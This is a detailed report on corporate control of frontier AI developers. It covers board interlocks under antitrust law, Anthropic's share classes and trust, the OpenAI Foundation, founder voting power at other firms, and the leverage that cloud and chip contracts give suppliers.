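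An earlier study by the law professor Yaron Nili found 2,180 overlaps in 2016 among the S&P 1500 alone. Nili counted any two companies with the same official industry code, which can group a sink maker with a toilet maker. His study is therefore a better guide to how often boards recruit from their own industry than to how often they break the law. Nili also found that these overlaps were increasing, although Chu and Davis showed that the S&P 1500 network as a whole had thinned out by 2010. Both findings can be true if boards stopped recruiting people who held many board seats but kept looking for directors who knew their industry.

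### The Andreessen Horowitz inquiry

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was investigating Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms. Its co-founder Ben Horowitz sits on the board of Databricks, and Martin Casado, a partner, sits on the board of Fivetran. Both companies sell software that helps businesses collect and organise data, some of it for use with AI, but neither develops frontier AI.

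The inquiry was nearly a year old by then, according to *The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats* (Stan, 2026). It began at about the same time as the department's review of Fivetran's plan to buy dbt Labs, where Casado also held a board seat. The department approved that purchase without conditions but continued to investigate the boards. It had made no final decision by August and could still close the case without acting. The department would not publicly confirm or deny the inquiry.

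The case would test the unsettled part of the law, since Horowitz and Casado are different people. It would also test what counts as competition. Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026) notes that Databricks and Fivetran compete in some areas and are partners in others. According to TechCrunch's *Why is the DOJ investigating Andreessen Horowitz’s board seats?*, they were not necessarily rivals when Andreessen Horowitz first invested. Databricks later entered Fivetran's main market with a product called Lakeflow, according to *司法部调查a16z董事会利益冲突 AI数据赛道引关注* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The date they became competitors would matter because the one-year grace period starts then.

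Venture capital firms had mostly escaped such attention. Axios attributes this to blurred boundaries between new technology markets and to exemptions for small companies, which covered many start-ups. Those exemptions matter less now that AI start-ups raise billions of dollars.

No outcome had become public by mid-November, when *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026) still described the inquiry as under way. The *Fortune* article opens with a similar case. Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital sits on the board of the delivery company DoorDash, and Ravi Gupta, also of Sequoia, is the lead independent director of Instacart, which DoorDash has agreed to buy. Lemley warns in the article that directors with ties to both sides may encourage a merger, which ends competition between the companies altogether. The board seats do not show that the directors encouraged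 this deal, and the two companies had already discussed a merger in 2021.

*Fortune* also reviewed filings, board disclosures and venture firms' websites, and found numerous cases in which partners of Sequoia, Iconiq or Bessemer Venture Partners sat on the boards of companies that competed or whose markets overlapped considerably. The review confirms that the practice is easy to find in public documents, but a search for examples can't show how common it is.

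### The boards of the AI companies

Among seven of the largest AI companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI), no two shared a director at the end of 2025. Boards change every year, so anyone mapping control needs to compare them again after each round of elections.

A board link between rivals can arise without a new appointment if the companies become competitors after a director has joined. Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, and a Google executive, Donald Harrison, joined its board. SpaceX did not sell AI models then, but it became a competitor of Google when it acquired Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026. If a Google executive still holds a seat, Section 8 would apply only if that person is an officer chosen by Alphabet's board or acts as Google's deputy. Even then, the one-year grace period could protect the seat until early 2027.

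Several directors of these companies are venture capitalists. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has been on Meta's board for years, as Masnick noted in June 2026. John Doerr, the chairman of Kleiner Perkins, sits on Alphabet's board, according to Fintool's *John Doerr*. Either seat would become an investor-level interlock if another partner of the same firm joined a competitor's board. If the firm only owns shares in a competitor, the link belongs in the ownership layer of the map.

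Past directorships do not count either, because Section 8 covers only simultaneous service. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, sat on the boards of Microsoft and Facebook years before he joined Anthropic's in 2025, so a map for 2025 should not show a board interlock between those companies and Anthropic on his account.

The clearest past overlap involved Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, who sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing possible conflicts with his investment firm's AI start-ups. He stayed on Microsoft's board, although he had co-founded another AI company, Inflection, in 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that Inflection's personal assistant competed with Microsoft's Copilot, that its language models competed with OpenAI's, and that governance experts wanted directors with such conflicts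 to step down. Legally, however, Hoffman's role at Inflection would have broken Section 8 only if he was a director or officer there and Inflection's competing sales were above the exemption threshold. Much of the conflict disappeared in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff.

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. OpenAI cited a possible future conflict with the AI work of his car company, Tesla. In both cases the director left without a court order. Directors of other companies have also resigned under pressure from regulators. In October 2022 the Justice Department announced that directors had resigned from five companies after it raised concerns, and two directors of the media company Warner Bros. Discovery did the same in 2024.

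### Observers

A board observer attends meetings and usually receives the directors' papers, but cannot vote. Microsoft gained an observer seat at OpenAI after the board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while antitrust agencies were examining the partnership. Later that month, Microsoft's annual report named OpenAI as a competitor.

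Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not observers. An observer cannot vote on a rival's plans but may learn about them as early as the directors do. On a map of control, an observer seat is therefore a tie that gives access to information and perhaps a chance to persuade, but no appointment or voting rights.

The agencies continued to raise concerns after these links ended. Miles and colleagues recount that, in a January 2025 report, the FTC flagged problems with a director sitting on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. That same month, the FTC and the Justice Department filed a statement in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, arguing that companies cannot dispose of a Section 8 claim just by ending the interlock. They filed it ten days before the change of administration, so it is uncertain whether the government still holds that view.

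A dispute in September 2026 shows why companies worry about observers. Chris Degnan, a board observer at the AI coding company Factory, left to become head of revenue at its direct competitor, Cognition. Factory's founder accused him of taking part in confidential discussions while arranging the move, and suspected that secrets had leaked. Degnan and Cognition's founder denied any wrongdoing. According to 虎嗅网's *硅谷没有忠诚* (2026), Khosla Ventures had invested in both companies. Two of its partners publicly disagreed about Degnan's conduct. Vinod Khosla defended him, but Keith Rabois thought it unethical to see a board's plans while interviewing with a rival.

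That disagreement fits poorly with the theory that an investment firm acts through its partners as one person, because Khosla Ventures had no single view for a deputy to carry out, at least in this dispute. The firm may still have had the power to impose one.

### Do young companies need these directors?

Venture capitalists defend such links partly by saying that nobody planned them. Nili, who has studied shared directors for years, told *Fortune* that they are a by-product of how venture capital works. A firm backs several similar start-ups, invests more in those that do well, and often takes a board seat when it invests a large sum. The start-ups then change their products and end up competing in the same market. EconoTimes' *Benchmark Partner Expects More Portfolio Companies to Overlap* (2026) reports that Benchmark, another venture capital firm, cares most about exclusivity when it first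 invests. If conflicts arise later, it relies on openness and on protecting what founders tell it.

The other part of the defence is expertise, since few people in a new field know both the technology and how to build a company. Miles and colleagues cite findings that start-ups with venture capitalists on their boards are more likely to reach the stock market and less likely to fail, and that small companies gain most from directors with several seats. Axios suggests that if the Justice Department applied Section 8 strictly, firms might take even fewer board seats, which could cause other problems.

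Miles and colleagues reply that a company can also become more valuable because its directors steer it away from a competitor, and the studies of expertise do not separate this effect from the benefit of expertise. None of the research they reviewed found that shared directors improve products. Expertise also explains why a start-up might want an experienced investor on its board, but not why that investor's firm must also have a seat on a direct competitor's board.

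They do accept that the ban may be too strict where experts are scarce and many companies compete. They propose that companies above a certain size notify the antitrust agencies before appointing a director with such a link, as companies already do before large mergers. The agencies could then approve links that bring needed expertise. The system would have to cover existing directors too, because in cases like Databricks and Fivetran the companies became rivals after the investor had backed them. An investor in that position could keep its shares and give up one of its two board seats, which the company could then fill with someone who has no tie to its competitor.

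## Who holds the shares, votes and appointment rights at the frontier AI developers?

An investor that gives up a board seat keeps its claim on the profits. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, separates economic rights from appointment rights to an unusual degree. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of the company but have no ordinary votes. Seven founders hold a bare majority of the votes, and a trust with no claim on the profits chooses most of the directors.

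### Anthropic's five classes of stock

A company must file a registration statement describing its business and stock before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, capped at 49.9% of the general vote |
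| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers matters put to the shareholders as a whole, including the election of three of the seven directors. A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it casts its 50.1% of that vote, so four people can direct it, as Wise points out. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, or roughly 1.3% of the company. Four founders who together hold about 5% of the economic rights can therefore decide any general vote that needs a simple majority.

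All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. After doing so, four of them would together own about 1% of the company but have exactly as much control as before. A founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the Class F vote, and issuing new stock does not dilute that say. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

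Public shareholders decide only when the founders are deadlocked. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and they divide three against three over a merger that 60% of the Class A votes favour. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40, and the merger passes.

The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. But *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted by Ya Libnan, says that the founders' successors also count towards the minimum, so the share could outlast the founders' careers. Once it ends, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according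 to *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters article, published by KSL. Someone who bought most of the shares could then replace only about a third of the directors in a year.

Even a complete shareholder list would not show who controls every vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, vote shares that belong to charities. Economic rights and votes should therefore be mapped separately, with the charities listed as owners of those shares and Amodei as the person who votes them.

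### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's status as a public benefit corporation did not let the public hold directors to its mission. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors profit. It made the trust a special shareholder with no financial stake, whose power to elect directors would grow over several years. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, though one of the four seats needs a further approval.

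The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who have since elected their own successors. In late 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant.

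Anthropic's trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a member of Founder LLC, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Advance notice gives a founder the chance to object to a future overseer, but not to veto the appointment.

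Accounts differ on what the trust can do besides choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block major decisions. loops, who read the charter in force before the listing, found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Popular AI notes that, according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Most likely, the trust can block decisions only through the directors it chooses. If they ignored its objections to a planned release, the release could go ahead before the trust replaced them.

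The trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling their seats. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for about five months the chief executive, a founder, could have won a vote in which the two groups opposed each other, even though the trust had the right to a majority.

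### Who can override the trust?

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, called the trust an experiment and described a "failsafe" that allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained seats, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. If Amazon and Google had been able to assemble the necessary majority, the trust would have been a weak check on the commercial pressure it was meant to resist.

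loops found that Anthropic's charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. Any power to override the trustees therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed that agreement and the founders' agreement with its registration statement on 26 October 2026.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The employees' votes come from Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that this stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E stock.

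On this reading, the trust is well protected against outside investors but less so against insiders. Amazon and Google have no votes, and public shareholders cannot outvote Founder LLC. The founders cannot remove the trust alone, but they need only persuade people who work for them. Those employees might refuse, particularly if they joined Anthropic because of its mission. But most of them also own shares, so the people who can overrule the financially disinterested trustees have a great deal of money at stake.

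### What Amazon and Google hold

Before the offering, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, which diluted both stakes. Zinner, citing the final prospectus, puts them at 14.6% and 13.4%, and the shares that the underwriters had an option to buy reduce these figures slightly further. Together, the two companies have a claim to about 28% of any profits Anthropic distributes.

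All of these shares are Class N, as are the shares that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of the chip maker TSMC bought for $26 billion in a private sale alongside the public one. Class N holders do vote where the law requires it. Delaware law, for example, generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter change that would harm that class in particular. Amazon and Google would probably dominate such a vote, which would protect their investment but not give them a say over Anthropic's models.

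The contracts also limit how much the two can own. If Google's full purchase would have taken it over an ownership threshold, its purchase agreement allowed it to buy fewer shares, with a note replacing the rest. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Since Amazon holds 14.6% of all the stock, the cap must be based on a different definition of its stake or have changed since October.

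Class N shares have no votes, but they generally become voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppose that two thirds of Anthropic's shares are Class A, roughly what remains after subtracting the known Class N holdings. If Amazon sold its whole stake to other investors, they would own about 18% of the enlarged Class A and have 9% of the general vote. The founders would still have 50.1%, so the buyers' 9% would come entirely from the other Class A holders' share of the vote. If the Class F share had already ended, the buyers would have about 18% of the general vote. An analyst should therefore record Amazon's Class N shares as having no votes today but potentially about 18% for a later buyer.

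### OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit that it renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares in the restructuring.

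A funding round in early 2026 diluted these stakes. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, so existing shareholders kept 730/852, or 86%, of their previous percentages. This gives

Foundation: 26% × 730/852 = 22%
Microsoft: 27% × 730/852 = 23%.

Amazon committed $50 billion, which would buy about 6%, and Nvidia committed $30 billion, for about 3.5%. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, committed another $30 billion and expected to own about 13% in total. Employees and all other investors would then have roughly a third. These estimates ignore new stock for employees and any later sale of shares. Amazon's stake is the least certain because only $15 billion of its money, enough to buy just under 2%, came without further conditions.

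The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. This is a stronger right than the Anthropic trust's, which covers four of seven board seats. The Foundation also has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model, while the Anthropic trust has no comparable direct power.

However, nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they had in effect appointed themselves. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Delaware's attorney general, who oversees nonprofits incorporated there, accepted the restructuring on condition that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. Two independent directors can question the others' decisions but cannot outvote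 them.

A map that places the Foundation above the company therefore shows the legal right correctly but shows little about who exercises it. To show that, the map also needs a separate node for each person on each board. If the same people fill most seats on both boards, one group in practice makes the decisions, and the Foundation is an independent check only to the extent that its other board members can influence that group.

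### SpaceX, xAI, X and Tesla

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined business at about $1.25 trillion. The ownership chain now runs from Musk to SpaceX to xAI to X. Investors in xAI received SpaceX shares, so they now own part of the rocket and satellite business as well.

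Before the merger, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX but had about 79% of its votes because some shares carried extra votes. Both percentages changed when SpaceX issued stock to xAI's investors and again when it went public later in 2026, so they are good evidence of who had control before the merger but not of the exact percentages in December. According to Ya Libnan, the public offering concentrated power with Musk. At Anthropic, by contrast, no single founder can direct the controlling vote.

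Tesla is tied to this group but is not part of the ownership chain. Musk is its chief executive and owned roughly 13% of its shares outright in 2025, with one vote per share. In January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. Once converted into SpaceX shares, that investment would amount to about 0.16% of SpaceX at the merger valuation, too little to give Tesla any influence over the company.

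Musk is the main link between Tesla and SpaceX. He can propose that Tesla buy xAI's models or that SpaceX use Tesla's batteries, and he has authority on both sides of the deal. But Tesla has its own board, and its other shareholders hold most of the votes and can sue if a deal favours SpaceX. A map should therefore show SpaceX, xAI and X as one controlled group and Tesla as a separate company with the same chief executive.

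### Alphabet and Meta

Google develops its Gemini models inside Alphabet, so control over them depends on who controls Alphabet's board. Alphabet's shares carry one vote, ten votes or none, depending on their class. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares. In 2025 they together held slightly over half of the votes but a little more than a tenth of the economic rights.

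Page and Brin have a majority only if they vote together. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, and everyone else together has just under half. If the two disagreed, whichever of them attracted more of the outside shareholders' votes would win. The Shapley-Shubik index assigns the founders all the voting power if they are treated as one bloc, but one third each to Page, Brin and the outsiders if those are treated as three blocs. Treating the founders as one bloc is reasonable given their decades of working together, but it assumes that they will vote the same way.

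Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025 with about 13% of the shares, which lets him elect every director and defeat any shareholder proposal alone. His shares also carry full economic rights, so he loses more than any other individual if Meta's value falls. Anthropic's Class F share does not tie control to financial exposure in this way, because it has no economic value and its holders can keep it after giving away nearly everything else.

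### Mistral and the Chinese developers

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in September 2025. It received about 11% of the company and a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which is advisory. ASML was then Mistral's largest outside investor, but neither the stake nor the seat lets it decide or block anything important, so ranking investors by investment alone would overstate its control.

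DeepSeek had the simplest structure of the leading Chinese developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of it through other companies in 2024, according to press reports based on Chinese company registrations. Any sale of shares since then would have reduced that percentage. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and at first took no money from venture capital firms.

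The largest documented stake in Moonshot belonged to a competitor, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models. Alibaba reported that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million by March 2024. Later funding rounds have diluted this stake. Its size also does not show how many votes or directors Alibaba has, because start-up investors usually negotiate those rights in private agreements.

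Chinese registrations can also hide foreign investors. Many Chinese technology companies raise money through a parent company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands. Foreign investors own shares in the parent, which controls the Chinese operating business through contracts. The Chinese registration may then show the founder as the owner of nearly everything, although investors elsewhere have claims on most of the profits. To find those investors, researchers need the parent's shareholder records, which are often private.

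Alibaba has one vote per share and no dominant shareholder, but a group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, has the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the Partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing these rights takes 95% of the votes cast. The Partnership resembles Anthropic's trust, except that its members are insiders and shareholders would find it almost impossible to remove.

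Direct state holdings in these companies appear small. In January 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary with online media businesses. Such stakes usually come with a board seat and influence over content, so they give the state much more power than a 1% holding normally would. But this one does not give the state a vote at the parent company or direct control over Qwen. Other developers have more conventional state investors. Z.ai, for instance, raised money from funds belonging to several Chinese cities before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

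The Chinese government has considerable regulatory power over all of these companies, whether or not it owns shares in them, and that power belongs in a separate layer of the map.

### How the rankings change

The table lists the leading holder of each kind of right. Its entries have dates that span more than two years, so it is a guide to each company's structure but doesn't show all the companies on the same date.

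| Developer | Economic rights | Votes | Appointment rights | Date | Strength of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Founder LLC 50.1% | Trust: four of seven directors | Nov 2026 | Strong: final prospectus, through Zinner |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 23%, Foundation about 22%, SoftBank about 13% | No full public breakdown | Foundation: all directors | Early 2026 | Medium: company statements, partly estimated |
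| SpaceX | Musk about 42% | Musk about 79% | Musk, through his votes | Before Feb 2026 | Medium: regulatory filings, now out of date |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, over a tenth together | Page and Brin, just over half | The founders, if they agree | 2025 | Strong: annual filings |
| Meta | Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg about 61% | Zuckerberg, through his votes | 2025 | Strong: annual filings |
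| Mistral | ASML about 11% | No full public breakdown | ASML has one advisory seat | Sept 2025 | Medium: company statements about one investor |
| DeepSeek | Liang about 84% | Liang | Liang, through his votes | 2024 | Weak: press reports of registrations |
| Moonshot | Alibaba about 36% | No full public breakdown | No full public breakdown | Mar 2024 | Medium: Alibaba's annual report, now out of date |
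| Alibaba | Dispersed shareholders | One vote per share | Partnership nominates up to a majority | 2025 | Strong: annual filings |

At Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek, one founder holds the most economic rights, votes and appointment rights, with a larger lead in votes than in economic rights. The choice of measure matters most at Anthropic, where each measure puts a different holder first. Amazon has the largest economic stake but no general votes. The seven founders together own about 9%, less than either Amazon or Google, but hold the most votes. The trust holds the most appointment rights and has no economic rights.

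At OpenAI, Microsoft and the Foundation hold nearly equal economic rights, but only the Foundation can choose directors. Microsoft could double its stake without gaining a board seat, and the Foundation could sell its shares and still choose directors if it kept its appointment rights.

The economic column also shows that the competing developers share several owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google has invested in Anthropic and SpaceX. If the analyst measures control by general votes, Amazon's control over Anthropic is zero in the common-ownership formula, so Amazon's 14.6% stake gives Anthropic's managers no reason to protect OpenAI's profits. The supply and financing contracts that come with many of these investments could still give Amazon some influence.

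### For and against control by founders or trustees

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with harm to people who have no contract with the company. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain over the risks it bears, such as the danger that a model might help someone build a weapon. Directors who answer only to shareholders have little reason to consider that danger. Anthropic therefore expected the trust to focus on extreme, long-term risks and leave ordinary business alone. The same reasoning supports giving control to founders who care about the mission, because investors then cannot replace them for turning down a profitable product.

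Anthropic has given up some revenue for reasons of this kind. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing capacity for research and safety, according to its filing. These choices are evidence of the founders' priorities. But Anthropic made them before the Class F share existed, while it was a private company whose investors had agreed to its terms, so they do not show that the founders need 50.1% of the votes to act on those priorities. Pressure from public shareholders may be harder to resist, however.

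Financial returns offer some reassurance to investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves performance, because founders can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy, so the companies with multiple share classes may have been the most promising ones.

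The main argument against founder control is that nobody can correct a serious mistake. In a recent example, Ya Libnan recounts that shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Outside shareholders with enough votes might have forced a change earlier and saved money, but they might also have done nothing, since the large index fund managers usually vote with management.

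Trustees could correct a founder's mistake, but only if they recognise it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. None of the four trustees in late 2026 comes from AI safety research, though Fontaine and Stubbs know national security well. A trustee can hire experts, but still needs some confidence in their own judgement to decide whether to remove a director over a disputed safety test.

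Trustees must also be able to act against determined opposition. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when profit and mission conflict, and recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but pressure from employees and investors brought him back four days later. Anthropic's structure takes much formal power from investors but gives employees more. It should therefore work best when the founders and trustees both want to resist investors, and is much less certain to work when the trustees want to stop the founders, which is when an independent check matters most.

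For three years, secrecy made the trust's strength hard for investors and the public to judge, and loops argued that a company with a public mission should publish the agreements that determine who governs it. The October filing largely resolved that complaint, but the trustees still choose one another, so no outsider can replace a trustee who does the job badly.

OpenAI's Foundation has the same weakness, but state attorneys general can take a nonprofit to court if it abandons its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general used this authority to set conditions on the 2025 restructuring. Attorneys general have many other duties and little expertise in AI, and they face elections. Even so, they give the public a way to challenge the Foundation. Meta's ordinary shareholders have no such recourse, because Zuckerberg can always outvote them.

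## How much control do cloud, chip and financing contracts give?

Amazon has no ordinary votes at Anthropic and cannot appoint a director, but Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing capacity over about ten years. This promise makes leaving Amazon very expensive, though it gives Amazon no say over which models Anthropic releases. Other terms in such contracts can restrict a laboratory's decisions more directly.

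### How a supplier can constrain a customer

| Contract term | Decision it affects | Limit on the supplier's power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusivity | Where the laboratory runs or sells its models | Ends with the contract |
| Minimum spending | Whether to move work to another cloud | The laboratory may leave if it keeps paying |
| Consent right | A named action, such as taking on new debt | No say over anything else |
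| Consultation or advance notice | None directly | The laboratory may ignore the advice |
| Access to models | Whether to keep methods and models private | The licence may expire or exclude later models |
| Priority for scarce chips | When the laboratory can train its next model | Matters little once chips are plentiful |
| Loan | Spending and borrowing until repayment | Usually few rights unless the borrower defaults |

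A right to consent to specified actions gives control over those actions, but a right to be consulted does not. Consultation does give a supplier advance notice, which it can use to prepare its objections or a competing product.

A minimum-spending commitment lets a laboratory use another cloud but removes the financial reason to do so. For example, a laboratory might have to pay its supplier $10 billion a year while a rival offers the same capacity for $7 billion. Switching would raise its annual bill to $17 billion, and the laboratory would save nothing even if the rival's capacity were free.

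A supplier's access to a laboratory's models matters most in a dispute between them, because a supplier with a licence can keep selling the models even if the laboratory has no chips to run them. Loans also give lenders more control after a default. The lender can often demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, and a borrower that cannot pay may have to give up rights that were not in the original contract.

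### Measuring dependence in both directions

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. For a supply contract, an analyst can estimate what each side would lose if the relationship ended:

loss = (monthly loss × months to find a replacement) / 2 + one-off switching cost

Dividing by two assumes that the replacement arrives at a steady rate, so that on average half of the loss continues during the search.

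Suppose the invented laboratory that gets 80% of its capacity from one supplier earns $500 million a month. If the contract ended, it would at first lose 80% of that, or $400 million a month. If it replaced the capacity steadily over nine months and spent $200 million adapting its software, it would lose $2 billion in total. The supplier earns $200 million a month from the laboratory. In a chip shortage, it could steadily replace that income within two months, so it would lose only $200 million, a tenth as much.

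If demand for chips falls and the supplier needs a year to find other customers, its loss rises to $1.2 billion. If the laboratory has prepared a second cloud and can move in three months, the laboratory's loss falls to $800 million. Although the contract and the 80% figure are unchanged, the supplier now depends more on the laboratory than the laboratory does on the supplier.

Public totals give a rough idea of these shares. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Oracle's contracts with OpenAI are worth about $300 billion, or 41% of OpenAI's total. But OpenAI is Oracle's only customer on the list, so Oracle may be the more dependent of the two. The totals include maximum amounts that the laboratories may never spend, and they don't show who supplies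 the capacity in use today.

Switching time is harder to find in public documents. Part of it comes from software. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) explains that Nvidia's widely used CUDA software works only with Nvidia chips. In early 2025, developers could use the chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only by renting them from those companies. This restriction has since loosened a little. Anthropic has agreed to lease Google's chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, but it would still depend on Google's design.

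### What the FTC found in private documents

The FTC report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies, even without a law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024, the FTC ordered all five companies to provide their agreements, their reasons for making them, and information about governance rights, product releases and regular meetings. The staff published their findings a year later, based on private documents from September 2024 or earlier.

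At least one agreement gave a cloud partner something close to control over product launches. It effectively required the developer to keep the models on the partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly, so the developer could not release a new model on its own service first or keep a better version there to attract customers. At least one cloud provider also had a right to advance notice of important decisions.

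Other terms gave the providers information about their partners. One provider saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Some companies placed engineers in each other's teams, which one of them described as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. According to the FTC, another provider valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning infrastructure. These arrangements don't let a provider decide what its partner does, but all three providers also develop models that compete with their partners'.

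The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud. One provider noted that this limited its risk, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. The providers needed the developers too. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive, and another wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a rival's chips.

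The FTC withheld many names to protect trade secrets, so readers usually can't tell which partnership contained which right. The launch condition is good evidence that such terms exist, but analysts can't tell which two companies agreed to it.

All five commissioners voted to release the report. According to the FTC, Chair Lina Khan said such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed the evidence from company documents but objected to the section on possible effects on competition. He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection and suggested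 studying whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech in consumer products.

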